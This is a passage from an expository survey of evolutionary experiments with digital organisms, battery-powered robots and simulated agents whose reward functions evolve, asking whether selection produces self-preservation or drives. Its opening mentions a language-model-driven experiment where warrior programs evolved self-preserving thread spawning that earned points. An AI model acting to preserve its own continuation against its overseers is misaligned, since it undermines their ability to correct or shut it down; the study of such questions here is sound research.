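Running many threads is self-preservation in the behavioural sense, and here it earned points directly. The contrast with Tierra suggests that programs evolve ways of staying alive when the designer rewards survival. But the experiments differed in other ways too. Only the warriors could overwrite one another, and the language model received a manual for the game and may have known some human strategies. Kumar and colleagues did not run a version in which survival earned nothing.

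Across 96 runs with different starting warriors, the winners' results against the human-written programs became slightly more alike, but their code did not. The same selection pressure could therefore produce similar behaviour through different code, which is a reason not to infer how a program works from what it does.

### Where the novelty stopped

A common objection to Tierra and its successors is that they produce a burst of new forms and then stop. Ray's own runs partly support this. When the rules favoured small programs, genomes shrank to a limit and stayed there however long the run lasted. The limit was 22 instructions in one run and 27 or 30 in others with the same settings, so some populations got stuck on a design that was not the best available. When the rules favoured no particular size, programs 80-odd instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed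 instructions. Within another one or two million executed instructions, they gave way to programs about 400 to 800 instructions long. Ray never saw a community move to a substantially larger size range after that and survive. *Computational Life* calls Tierra's dynamics "limited but interesting".

Some evidence points the other way. In one run where the rules favoured large programs, genomes grew past 23,000 instructions with no apparent limit, though a longer program need not do anything new. The program that claimed double memory is a better example, because by the end of its long run it had also evolved a copying loop that moved three instructions per pass instead of one, a technique human programmers call unrolling the loop. Ray examined only one program from the end of that run, so he may have missed others.

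Guttenberg and Goldenfeld (2007), in *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics*, report open-ended growth of complexity in a simulation of digital predators and prey. They attribute it to genetic changes that work the same way however complex an organism already is. If they are right, a plateau is not inevitable in digital evolution. But a more complex organism need not have anything like a motive.

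The plateau limits what Tierra can show about complex minds. Exploitation appeared early, in programs with a few dozen instructions, so it can evolve without a complex mind. The absence of programs that guarded their own existence is much weaker evidence, because an agent that could foresee its own end might act to prevent it, and evolution in Tierra never came near such an agent. Ray's language also had no instruction for inspecting the death queue, so no program could have evolved to respond to its own place in it.

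## Robots that had to stay charged and spread their controllers

A robot with a battery has to find energy, unlike a program in Tierra. Researchers at Paris-Sud and in Okinawa built worlds in which a robot had to meet other robots to reproduce, and lost its chance to do so if it ran out of charge. Charging often left less time for meeting other robots, so these experiments test fairly directly whether selection produces self-preservation.

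### Evolution without a score

Bredeche and Montanier (2010), in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*, introduced an algorithm called mEDEA. Every robot follows the same steps:

1. It loads a genome, which sets the connection strengths in its controller.
2. It drives around for a fixed lifetime and keeps broadcasting the genome to any robot within a short range.
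3. Meanwhile, it stores the genomes that it receives in a list.
4. At the end of the lifetime it deletes its own genome, picks one from the list at random, mutates it slightly and loads it.
5. It empties the list and starts again. If the list was already empty, the robot stands still until another comes close enough to send it a genome.

In this open-ended selection, each robot picks its next genome at random from its list, so a genome on more lists is more likely to be picked. If every list holds eight genomes, a genome that reached twelve robots will average 12/8 = 1.5 copies in the next generation, and one that reached four will average 0.5. If every robot reached every other, all genomes would have the same prospects, and any difference in their number of copies would be due to chance.

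A genome therefore needs its robot to keep running and to meet others. Bredeche and Montanier call the first pressure "extrinsic motivation" and the second "intrinsic motivation", though neither term refers to anything inside the robot. The pressures are unequal because the robot deletes its genome at the end of its lifetime however well charged it is, so a genome whose robot keeps running but meets no others leaves no copies.

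### Free energy, then food

The first experiment had 100 simulated robots. Their controllers received readings from eight distance sensors, the direction and distance of the nearest food item, and the robot's energy level. For the first 75 generations, the robots did not need food to keep running. For the next 75, the researchers made them depend on food, without changing the algorithm. A robot used one unit of energy per step, a lifetime lasted 400 steps, and each food item supplied 100 units. A robot that ran out of energy stopped and lost its genome. The system later recharged it, but it then had to wait to receive a genome from another robot.

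Food was scarce by design. The arena had 2,000 food items, and each took 4,000 steps to grow back when all 100 robots were active. At that rate, the arena could supply at most 2,000 × 100 / 4,000 = 50 units per step, half of what the robots used. Food grew back faster when fewer robots were active, but not fast enough to keep 80 of them running, even with perfect coordination.

*Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, by Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, reports the results more fully. While energy was free, the robots evolved to avoid obstacles but explored little. When they began to need food, the number of active robots dropped, then recovered within a few generations as the few genomes that coped spread through the population. The robots now travelled long distances, which kept them from getting stuck in areas without food.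 They also drove towards food under certain conditions, for example preferring areas with few obstacles when their energy was low. Three of the 100 runs ended in extinction.

On average, the robots took in about as much energy as they used, which was enough to keep going but less than they could have gathered. Bredeche and colleagues explain that more time spent gathering energy may mean less time for meeting other robots. Another reason is probably that charge left over at the end of a lifetime stayed in the robot and benefited the next genome, which might come from a different line.

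The experiment did not score genomes, so the researchers had to check separately whether later ones spread better. They took one genome from each of ten randomly chosen generations, put each into ten robots, switched off mutation and counted the copies after 100 generations. Across more than 1,000 such contests, genomes from later generations tended to win.

### A sun that gave no energy

In a second experiment, the robots again did not have to gather energy, and the researchers added a "sun" at one end of the arena. The robots could sense its direction and distance, but it supplied nothing and they could drive through it. It moved to the opposite end every 50 generations.

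Most populations evolved to gather at the sun anyway. Bredeche and colleagues tried 213 combinations of population size and radio range, with 24 runs of each, and an expert classified one randomly chosen run per combination. The robots gathered at the sun in 59% of these runs and at the opposite end in 8%. In another 20% the robots died out, mostly in small populations with a short radio range. In populations of at least 50 robots, all the robots went to the sun in 85% of runs.

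The sun was useful as a meeting place. A robot that drove there found others to receive its genome, provided that they drove there too. In the 8% of runs where the robots went to the far end instead, that end served the same purpose. The sun had no effect on the robots' energy, although someone who saw only how strongly they were attracted to it might conclude that they went there to recharge.

The researchers repeated the experiment with up to 20 real robots, each about seven centimetres wide. In one trial, all 19 robots were active and most were near the sun when a researcher moved it. The number of active robots fell to 14, then recovered to 18 as they converged on the new position. Populations that ignored the sun lost no robots when it moved, but the populations with the most active robots were ones that followed it. Following the sun therefore probably helped overall.

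### Taking less than a full meal

In *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons*, Montanier and Bredeche asked whether mEDEA robots would evolve restraint when they shared a limited resource. They gave the controller a third output, which set how much of a food item's 50 units the robot took. The item then disappeared and grew back after a delay proportional to the amount taken. If taking all 50 units removed the item for 400 steps, taking 10 removed it for 80.

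The researchers tested 16 full delays between 25 and 400 steps, with 600 runs of each. They measured restraint as the energy a robot had room for in its battery but left behind. For example, a robot with room for 100 more units that took 20 from an item holding 50 left 30. When the full delay was under 100 steps, the robots typically took nearly everything they could. From 100 steps upwards, they regularly left some.

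Montanier and Bredeche call this altruism, which is debatable because their measure counts the energy a robot left behind, not the descendants it lost by doing so. A robot with enough charge for the rest of its lifetime may lose nothing by taking less, and one that stays nearby may find the item regrown sooner. Restraint made food available more often to passing robots, but it didn't increase the amount that could grow back. When full regrowth takes 400 steps, an item supplies 50 units per 400 steps or 25 units per 200, which is the same rate.

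Restraint also did not always help the population survive. In one test, the researchers evolved robots for 1,000 generations with a full delay of 400 steps, then cut it to 200. At first the robots became greedier, which kept more of them active. Then restraint increased again, and the number of active robots fell to a lower, stable level. Montanier and Bredeche suspect that mEDEA trades some survival for stable lines of descent, but they say they don't fully understand why the greedier robots disappeared.

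Favouring relatives had a similar effect. Instead of choosing its next genome at random, each robot compared three and took the one most like its previous genome. Restraint roughly doubled, but fewer robots stayed active, and populations died out about as often as before. Montanier and Bredeche conclude that evolution of this kind "does not automatically lead to the best survival strategy".

### Robots that learned to charge and mate

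mEDEA robots don't learn during their lifetimes. The Cyber Rodents in Okinawa did, so their behaviour also involved an internal reward. Elfwing (2007), in *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability*, gives the aim of the project as finding out where our own reward and emotional systems come from, by building agents that must preserve and reproduce themselves as animals do.

A Cyber Rodent is a small wheeled robot with a camera. It recharges by capturing batteries and reproduces by exchanging genomes through an infrared port on its front, so two robots have to face each other to mate. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007) had only a few robots, so they had each one host a population of virtual individuals that took turns controlling it. They compared this method with ordinary centralised selection in simulation and transferred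 the evolved solutions to two real robots.

In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, Elfwing and Doya (2014) used the method in simulation to study what robots do when charging conflicts with mating. Four robots shared an arena 2.5 metres square with between 4 and 16 batteries. Each robot hosted 20 individuals, which lived for up to 1,200 steps. An individual started with 400 units of energy out of a possible 500, lost one per step, gained up to 100 from each battery and died at zero, so it needed about eight batteries to live all 1,200 steps.

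When two individuals mated, each had a chance of producing offspring equal to its charge as a fraction of the maximum. The expected number of offspring was

*F* = *M* × (*E*own + *E*other)

Here *M* is the number of matings, and *E*own and *E*other are the average charges of the individual and its partners at those matings, on a scale from 0 to 1. There was no central scoring, and the next generation was a random sample of the offspring.

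Each individual learned to forage, to wait for a mate and to mate, and started from scratch. It received a reward of 1 for capturing a battery and 1 for a successful mating. Evolution could not alter these two rewards, but it could alter 51 genes:

- Five genes determined when to choose foraging and when to choose mating.
- Four genes set features of the learning process, such as those that control how fast an agent learns and how much it explores.
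- The other 42 shaped additional rewards that guided the learning.

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, describe such shaping rewards as richer signals that lead a learner towards situations with high rewards. Without them, a robot would receive nothing until it happened to reach a battery or a mate. The Cyber Rodents' shaping rewards had a standard form:

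extra reward = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Φ gives each situation a value, *s* is the situation before a step, *s*′ is the situation after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If Φ is higher near a battery, the robot gains a small reward by approaching and loses it by backing away. In theory, rewards of this form can speed up learning but do not change which behaviour is best in the long run. Evolution could therefore help the robots learn faster how to get batteries and mates, but it could not give them new goals.

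Quicker learning had a large effect on the number of offspring. When the average time needed for a successful mating was one step shorter, about a quarter of a second, each individual had roughly one more offspring. The shaping rewards strongly influenced how efficiently the robots mated.

### Recharging or waiting for a mate

After 1,000 generations, nearly all the robots went for a battery if they could see only a battery, and mated if they could see only another robot's face. They differed when they saw both a battery and the tail-lamp of a robot facing away. *Foragers* went for the battery, while *trackers* followed the other robot and waited for it to turn round, as long as their own charge was high enough.

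The populations differed too, although they had evolved under the same rules. Of 70 populations, ten for each of seven battery counts, 33 were mainly foragers, 28 were mainly trackers, and nine were mixed, with distinct groups. For four of the seven battery counts, a mixed population had the most offspring. Elfwing and Doya found no effect of the number of batteries on which strategies evolved, though one might expect scarcity to favour foragers.

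The researchers studied one mixed population in detail, from an arena with four batteries. The table shows how its robots used their time and the results of later tests in which the researchers fixed the proportions of the two types.

| | Foragers | Trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime spent foraging | 77.5% | 57.6% |
| Lifetime spent waiting for a mate | 0.6% | 21.5% |
| Average charge when mating | 81% | 77% |
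| Matings if all robots are of this type | About 10 | About 13 |
| Offspring if all robots are of this type | About 16 | About 20 |

The formula explains the last row. Among their own kind, foragers have 10 × (0.81 + 0.81) = 16.2 expected offspring and trackers have 13 × (0.77 + 0.77) = 20.0, because the trackers' more frequent matings outweigh their slightly lower charge.

Foragers survived in the mixed population because trackers waited for chances to mate, so foragers didn't have to. A forager surrounded by trackers could concentrate on batteries and still mate almost 13 times. When foragers made up less than about a quarter of the population, they had more offspring than trackers and became more common. Above that share, they had fewer and declined. A quarter corresponds to one forager in a group of four, with the three trackers adjusting their positions to it.

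The median tracker went for the battery like a forager when its charge was below about 40% of the maximum, and waited when its charge was higher. This threshold is an average over different distances to the battery and the other robot. In the last generation there were two groups of trackers, with median thresholds of about 22% and 48%.

The Cyber Rodent chose between batteries and mates using a single weighted sum of five inputs, one of which was its charge, and it chose mating whenever the sum was above zero. This dependence on charge resembles the rat that stops pressing a lever for pellets when it is full, but the robot's rule requires no knowledge of what a battery does. The robots had an internal reward for batteries, but their switching is not evidence that they represented survival as a goal.

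### Whether the robots stayed alive for its own sake

Robots in both series of experiments evolved to keep themselves charged, but apparently only as far as this helped spread copies of their genomes. mEDEA robots gathered only roughly as much energy as they used. Trackers passed up visible batteries for a chance to mate. Foragers kept a higher charge, but this may not have been for self-preservation, since an individual with 250 units was in no immediate danger but had only half a fully charged robot's chance of producing offspring. Capturing a battery could also let a robot mate again sooner, because after mating it had to capture a battery or wait 20 steps before it could choose to mate again.

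Robots that ran out of energy could not reproduce, and a tendency to avoid running out evolved. At the other extreme, the Q\*bert player repeatedly jumped to its death and kept scoring. The difference suggests that self-preservation depends on how much dying reduces the number of descendants.

However, "for its own sake" can also describe what an individual pursues, rather than why the tendency evolved. A Cyber Rodent received its reward for a battery whether or not it ever mated again. It therefore learned to capture batteries as an end in itself, even though selection favoured this because it led to offspring. A robot that could no longer reproduce would probably have gone on recharging. Neither group tested this, for example by disabling the infrared ports of older robots and recording whether they still went for batteries. Selection could not have removed the habit from robots that had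 finished reproducing, unless the habit harmed their relatives. Robots could therefore keep recharging after it stopped helping them reproduce, but that would be different from having a drive strong enough to override reproduction.

### What the designers had made inevitable

A sceptic could object that none of this shows selection producing a survival drive, because the designers made energy necessary and then found robots that sought energy. For the Cyber Rodents the objection is almost entirely right. The designers supplied a reward for batteries and a separate foraging behaviour to learn, so evolution had only to adjust when and how well the robots foraged. (In a later simulation, Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, let the rewards themselves evolve.)

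This objection is weaker against mEDEA. Those robots had sensors for food and for their own charge, but no reward for using them. Evolution had to find connection strengths that turned the readings into useful movement, and in three runs the population died out before that happened. Still, any population that lasted had to be getting energy, so it is not very surprising that the survivors sought food.

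Robots gathered at a useless sun, and greedier robots kept more of the population active and then disappeared. The rules did not make either result inevitable, and the need for energy does not explain them. Nor does it explain why the same rules produced some populations of foragers, some of trackers and some with both.

The mixed populations also depended on how genes were arranged and inherited. The five genes that controlled the choice between foraging and mating lay next to each other, and crossover was rare, so an offspring had only a 0.8% chance of inheriting a mixture of those genes from both parents. Elfwing and Doya expect that if mixing had been much more frequent, separate foragers and trackers would have been difficult or even impossible to maintain.

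## Simulated agents that evolved their own rewards

The designers of the Cyber Rodents fixed the rewards for batteries and matings, so evolution could speed up the robots' learning but could not change what they found rewarding. In other simulations, selection, or a search used in its place, shaped the reward function that each agent started life with and learned its behaviour from. These experiments are the best evidence on drives in the sense of internal rewards, because researchers can read the reward function directly.

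### Inherited judgements and learned actions

An agent that learns by trial and error needs a signal of success, and in nature nobody supplies one. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn when natural selection was the only feedback. They gave each agent two small neural networks. The evaluation network turned what the agent sensed into a single number rating how good its situation was. The agent inherited this network and kept it unchanged for life. The action network chose the agent's movements. The agent also inherited this network's starting connections, but learning changed them.

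The agent's reward at each step was the change in its own rating:

reward = *e*(now) − *e*(one step ago)

The agent became more likely to repeat its last action in the same situation if the rating had risen, and less likely if it had fallen. Suppose an evaluation network gives 0.4 to open ground and 0.7 to a plant within reach. Walking up to a plant then brings a reward of 0.3, and the agent learns to approach plants. If a mutation swaps the two ratings, the agent learns by the same process to avoid plants, and it starves. Learning can't correct the mistake, because the ratings are inherited and stay fixed during the agent's life.

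The agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, trees to shelter in and carnivores that hunted them. Selection was open-ended. Ackley and Littman compared populations that both learned and evolved with populations that did only one or neither, and found that those that did both survived to the end of the simulation most often.

The original paper reported few of its settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo therefore rebuilt the world for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps. They also tested agents that used short lists of if-then rules instead of neural networks.

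| | Neural networks: average survival in steps | Neural networks: trials that lasted 2,000 steps | Rule lists: average survival in steps | Rule lists: trials that lasted 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% | 1,277 | 22.6% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% | 1,149 | 13.8% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% | 1,013 | 6.4% |
| Neither (fixed random connections) | 905 | 3.3% | – | – |

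Combining evolution with learning again worked best, but evolution added only about 60 steps to what neural networks achieved by learning alone. Replacing the networks with rule lists added about 200. Networks that evolved without learning did worse than networks with fixed random connections, and also did worse than agents that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps on average. One likely reason is that 2,000 steps gave evolution very little time. An agent with a full store of energy could make 333 moves before it starved, which means many trials can have covered only a few generations.

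Learning also helped in populations without inheritance, where selection cannot have produced the ratings. Longer survival is therefore poor evidence that a population has evolved accurate judgements. Showing that it has requires examining the evaluation networks themselves, as Ackley and Littman did.

### How inherited judgements decayed

Ackley and Littman kept one well-adapted population running for millions of steps, far beyond the original time limit. The population thrived for a long time before going extinct, and two effects appeared during that run.

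At first, the agents had to learn to approach plants, and they could do so only if their evaluation networks rated plants highly. Later, some agents inherited action networks that already made them approach plants. These agents ate sooner because they did not have to learn, so they left more descendants, and the learned behaviour gradually became innate. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

Once a behaviour is innate, the evaluation behind it matters less. An agent that approaches plants from birth eats even if its evaluation network rates plants as bad, so mutations that spoil the rating do little harm and can accumulate. Ackley and Littman called this *shielding*, because the good action network shields the bad evaluation network from selection.

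A standard calculation from population genetics shows roughly how easily this can happen. Suppose that one newborn in a hundred carries a new mutation that ruins its rating of plants. If the ruined rating halves an agent's number of offspring, mutation and selection balance when about 0.01 / 0.5 = 2% of agents have it. If it reduces the number by only 2%, they balance at 0.01 / 0.02 = 50%. If the reduction is less than 1%, selection cannot keep the good rating in the population, so the rating can disappear while it is still slightly useful.

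Shielding separates two of the meanings of "drive". An agent could flee from carnivores all its life even though its evaluation network rated carnivores as good. It would have a drive to avoid predators in the behavioural sense, but its internal reward would favour being near them. This mismatch can become dangerous because the agent still learns. Each time it gets away from a carnivore, its rating falls, which makes it slightly less likely to flee next time.

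The evidence for shielding comes from a single population, and the new version of the experiment adds none because its trials were too short. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo suggest looking for it in longer runs. But shielding requires only mutation and a behaviour that no longer depends on the judgement, so it is probably not unique to that run.

### The best reward for a given learner

Ackley and Littman let a population find its own rewards. A group around the computer scientist Satinder Singh instead asked which reward function selection ought to favour. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the *optimal reward function*, *r*\*, as follows:

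*r*\* = arg max over *r* in *R* of 𝔼[*F*(*h*)], where *E* ~ *P* and *h* ~ ⟨*A*(*r*), *E*⟩

- *A* is the agent, including its senses, its memory and the way it learns.
- *R* is the set of reward functions that the agent could have, and *r* is one of them.
- *E* is an environment, and *P* is the probability distribution it comes from.
- *h* is the history of one lifetime, in which agent *A* lives in environment *E* and learns from reward function *r*.
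- *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that lifetime, for example the number of meals eaten.
- 𝔼 means the average over many environments and lifetimes, and "arg max" picks the reward function for which this average is highest.

Selection is a search for a reward function that makes learning agents fit. Within that search, each agent learns during its life which behaviour brings reward. The agent never receives *F* and may have no way of sensing it.

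The set *R* always includes a *fitness-based* reward, which the agent receives whenever its fitness goes up. The optimal reward can therefore never do worse than the fitness-based one. It can do better, and then selection favours agents rewarded for something other than fitness.

Singh and colleagues used exhaustive search, so they showed which rewards selection would favour but not that evolution would find them. Later work makes this gap look smaller. Barto (2010) describes a method that starts from a random reward function and improves it in small steps, each in the direction that raises fitness most steeply. It found high-performing rewards in both of the worlds described next.

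### How drinking acquired a reward of its own

In the first world, agents got hungry and thirsty. Only eating raised their fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues put food in one corner of a six-by-six grid and water in another. These corners differed between environments but stayed the same throughout an agent's life of 75,000 steps. Eating relieved hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to the agent's fitness. Drinking relieved thirst for ten steps on average, because thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at every step.

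The reward function with the highest average fitness had these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The best reward function made a drink worth almost as much as a meal, although drinking was only a means to eating. The agents were hungry nearly all the time, so the first row mattered most. A hungry agent got 0.04 more per step if it was not thirsty, or about 0.4 over the ten steps that a drink lasted. A meal raised the reward from −0.01 to 0.5 for one step, a gain of 0.51.

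Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, but the size of the penalty mattered, and fitness peaked when it was 0.04. With a penalty of 0.4, one drink would bring as much reward as about eight meals. Some tested functions made relief from thirst too attractive, and their agents were thirsty far less often but ate too seldom.

The value of 1.0 in the second row, which seems to reward being thirsty after a meal, is probably an accident. An agent is seldom free of hunger, and even more rarely both free of hunger and thirsty, so this value had little effect on fitness. Selection acts only weakly on a reward that rarely affects what the agent does, as with the shielded ratings in Ackley and Littman's population.

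Among the fitness-based rewards, agents that received 0 when hungry did very poorly, and agents that received a small negative reward did much better. This is probably because an agent starts out estimating the reward for every action at about zero. If each step brings a small penalty, every action it has tried looks worse than the ones it has not, so it explores. The penalty helped even though it carried no information about where the food was.

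### Playing with empty boxes

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any outside reward. Under Clark Hull's theory of motivation, the leading one at the time, all motives derive from bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, so an animal enjoys exploring only because exploring has led to food in the past. Most psychologists came to reject this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate it with food, and exploring stays rewarding without being paired with food again, so evolution must have made it rewarding from the start.

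Singh's second world shows how that could happen. Two boxes stood in corners of the grid, and a closed box contained food. When an agent opened a box, the box stayed half open for one step, during which the agent could eat. The food then escaped, and the open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each meal added 1 to fitness. In one condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so agents could not raise their fitness during that time.

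Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. The table gives the best ones, with the best fitness-based rewards for comparison.

| State of the agent and the boxes | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: fitness-based | Food only later: best | Food only later: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
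| Hungry, one box half open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food was always available, agents received a positive reward for opening a box before they had eaten anything. All the rewards for hungry agents were negative when food came late, but the reward was -0.01 for a half-open box and -0.05 for every other state, so opening a box was still a hungry agent's best option.

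Agents with this second reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. They had never eaten, so they cannot have learned to like boxes by associating them with food. By the time food appeared, they knew how to reach and open both boxes, and they ate at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents with the fitness-based reward had to start learning then, and their eating rate rose only gradually.

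The best rewards also affected how the agents ate. An open box took ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box took fewer, so an agent did better by going back and forth than by waiting. These rewards were higher for eating when both boxes were open, which was more likely if the agent had just come from the other box. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but this did not help because the agents did not stop to eat.

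### Why fitness makes a poor reward

A third experiment had the largest effect. The agent lived in a tiny grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The agent could not see the worm until it reached that end. When it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors.

The reward had two parts:

reward = β₁ × (1 if just fed, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/*c*)

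*c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The second part is a reward for novelty, which is 0 when *c* is 1, 0.5 when *c* is 2 and 0.99 when *c* is 100. The weights β₁ and β₂ determine how much food and novelty, respectively, contribute to the total reward.

| | Weight on food | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
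| No reward (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its life. It planned its moves with a model learned from experience, but the model's predictions depended only on what the agent could currently sense. The model therefore predicted worms in places where the agent had already eaten one, and the agent got stuck. Moving at random worked far better. The best reward function gave more than six times as much reward for an action the agent had not tried for a hundred steps as for eating a worm, which kept the agent moving from corridor to corridor. Its model still predicted worms that were not there, but the agent did not stay to wait for them.

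Real animals sometimes have similar priorities. Singh and colleagues mention hungry rats that explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and rats that crossed electrified grids to reach new places.

In all three worlds, the best reward made up for something the agent lacked. In the boxes world, the agents did not live long enough to learn the best behaviour from meals alone. In the corridors, they could not sense or remember where the worm could be. If agents could learn for long enough in an unchanging world and sense everything relevant, a simple fitness-based reward would eventually lead them to the best behaviour. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reach a similar conclusion about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants if that were all they wanted. People don't understand the world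 that well, so they leave more descendants if evolution makes them value intermediate things such as food and sex.

Selected drives are therefore stand-ins for fitness. Eating and sex are more closely connected with leaving descendants than play is, but even they only predict it. On this view, the usual distinction between extrinsic motives, such as hunger, and intrinsic ones, such as curiosity, is a matter of how direct the connection is.

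Under this argument, a better learner could still keep its stand-ins for fitness. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, selection doesn't favour the one that matches fitness. A drive that made up for an ancestor's limitations could persist in descendants that no longer have those limitations, as long as it did little harm.

Whether these agents also represented goals depends on how they learned. The agents in the first two worlds stored a value for each action in each state and picked the action with the highest value. If food had suddenly become worthless to them, they would have kept going to it until they had relearned those values. The agent in the corridors replanned at every step using its model and its reward function, so if its weight on food had been set to zero, its next plan would have ignored food. It would therefore come close to passing the devaluation test, and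 so has a better claim to representing a goal than any of the robots or digital organisms in the earlier experiments.

### When the world changes

A reward that stands in for fitness works only while it still predicts fitness. A thirst penalty of 0.04 suits a world in which thirst prevents eating. If thirst no longer prevented eating, the agents would still walk to the water and would miss meals as a result. The search for a reward function ends before an agent is born, so the agent can learn new ways to get reward but cannot change what is rewarded.

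In the boxes world, this rigidity was an advantage. Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping reward for opening boxes, like those of the Cyber Rodents, would have lost its influence as learning went on, so it would have helped only if it lasted until the food came. The rewards they found did not fade. But an agent that opens empty boxes for 10,000 steps before food comes behaves, during those steps, just like an agent in a world where food never comes. They did not test such a world, where agents with the same reward would presumably have opened empty boxes until they died.

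Evolution can keep adjusting rewards if the population keeps reproducing. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, each agent inherited a reward function from its parent and learned from it. Its chances of dying or having young depended on its age and energy, with no central scoring. The rewards started at random values, and a positive reward for food reliably evolved. The reward for moving, which used energy, became slightly negative in some cases, as one would expect, but strongly positive in others, which made the agents restless and inefficient foragers. When the researchers added poor or poisonous foods, the rewards for these less important foods remained unstable. This fits the pattern in the older experiments, where selection reliably shaped only the rewards that mattered most.

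*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025, *Journal of Machine Learning Research*) describes simulated agents whose reward functions change while they are learning. Bailey exposed a population of these agents to threats to its survival that required new behaviour. The agents gave up a behaviour they had initially found rewarding after it became harmful, and they responded appropriately to new kinds of object. Drives therefore do not have to be fixed at birth, but Bailey's agents could revise theirs because he had given them a procedure for doing so. Without such a procedure, an agent's drives can change only through selection.

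### Rewards for what happens to others

All the rewards so far concerned the agent's own food, water or surroundings. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let evolution shape rewards that depended on other agents. Five agents at a time collected apples in one of two games. In Cleanup, apples stopped growing unless an agent left the orchard to clean a polluted river. In Harvest, apples grew back only where others remained nearby, so overpicking could strip an area permanently. Both games are social dilemmas, in which each agent does better by leaving the cleaning or restraint to others, but all do badly if they all do this.

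Each player learned from the apples it collected plus an extra internal reward. A small neural network calculated the extra reward from how well all five players had been doing, and evolution set the network's connections. Evolution could therefore make another player's success good, bad or irrelevant to a player.

The researchers varied who played with whom and whose success counted as fitness.

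| Extra reward | How they matched players | What counted as fitness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At random | The player's own apples | Little cooperation |
| None | Cooperative players together | The player's own apples | No better |
| Each player's own network | At random | The player's own apples | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| Each player's own network | Cooperative players together | The player's own apples | High cooperation |
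| One network shared by all five | At random | The group's apples | High cooperation |

Cooperation needed both a social reward that could evolve and a way of matching cooperative players with one another. When players met at random and each had its own network, the networks tended to evolve toward selfish behavior, because a player that spent its time cleaning the river fed four others who might do nothing in return. Matching cooperative players was not enough if they had no social reward to evolve.

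The matching played the same role as relatedness in Hamilton's rule, because it made a cooperative player more likely than chance to meet other cooperators. But the researchers had to specify what counted as cooperative, such as how much a player had cleaned. The shared network required no such definition. It evolved as a separate unit, with a copy in all five players, and was selected by their total. This amounts to scoring the group, but it also makes the players clones as far as their social rewards are concerned. Like Muir's experiment with caged hens, the design combines kinship with group selection, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

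The result is evidence that selection does not always make agents selfish, and that concern for others does not always evolve when it would benefit everyone. It goes further than the food-sharing robot experiment because the players learned their behaviour from an evolved reward, and nobody gave them an output for sharing. But cooperation alone does not show what the reward favoured, because a network that penalised a player for getting ahead of the others could lead to much the same behaviour as one that rewarded it for their success.

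### Who chose what could be rewarded

In each of these experiments, the designers chose what the agents could care about, and evolution or search set how much they cared about it. In the hungry-thirsty world, rewards could depend on hunger and thirst but not on location. In the boxes world, Singh and colleagues included the state of the boxes so that agents could be rewarded for playing with them, and they chose the values to test after some experience with that world. They added the novelty term for the corridors because they expected systematic exploration to help. Wang and colleagues supplied information about the other players' success.

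Curiosity and concern for others therefore came partly from the designers, who suspected that such rewards would be useful, made them available, and tested whether selection would use them and how strongly. Selection could have failed to use them, as it did in Cleanup when players were matched randomly. No one could have guessed the precise weights either, such as a preference for novelty more than six times as strong as the one for food.

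Ackley and Littman's design was less restrictive. Its evaluation network could rate anything the agent sensed as good or bad. In the 2026 version, the agent had 28 inputs, which covered nearby plants, trees, walls, carnivores and other agents, and its own health and energy. An agent still could not come to value something it had no input for.

The choice of worlds also ruled out some drives. Singh's agents all lived for a set number of steps, whatever they did. A reward for staying alive would have made no difference to their fitness, so the search could not have favoured one.

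## Selection among agents built on language models

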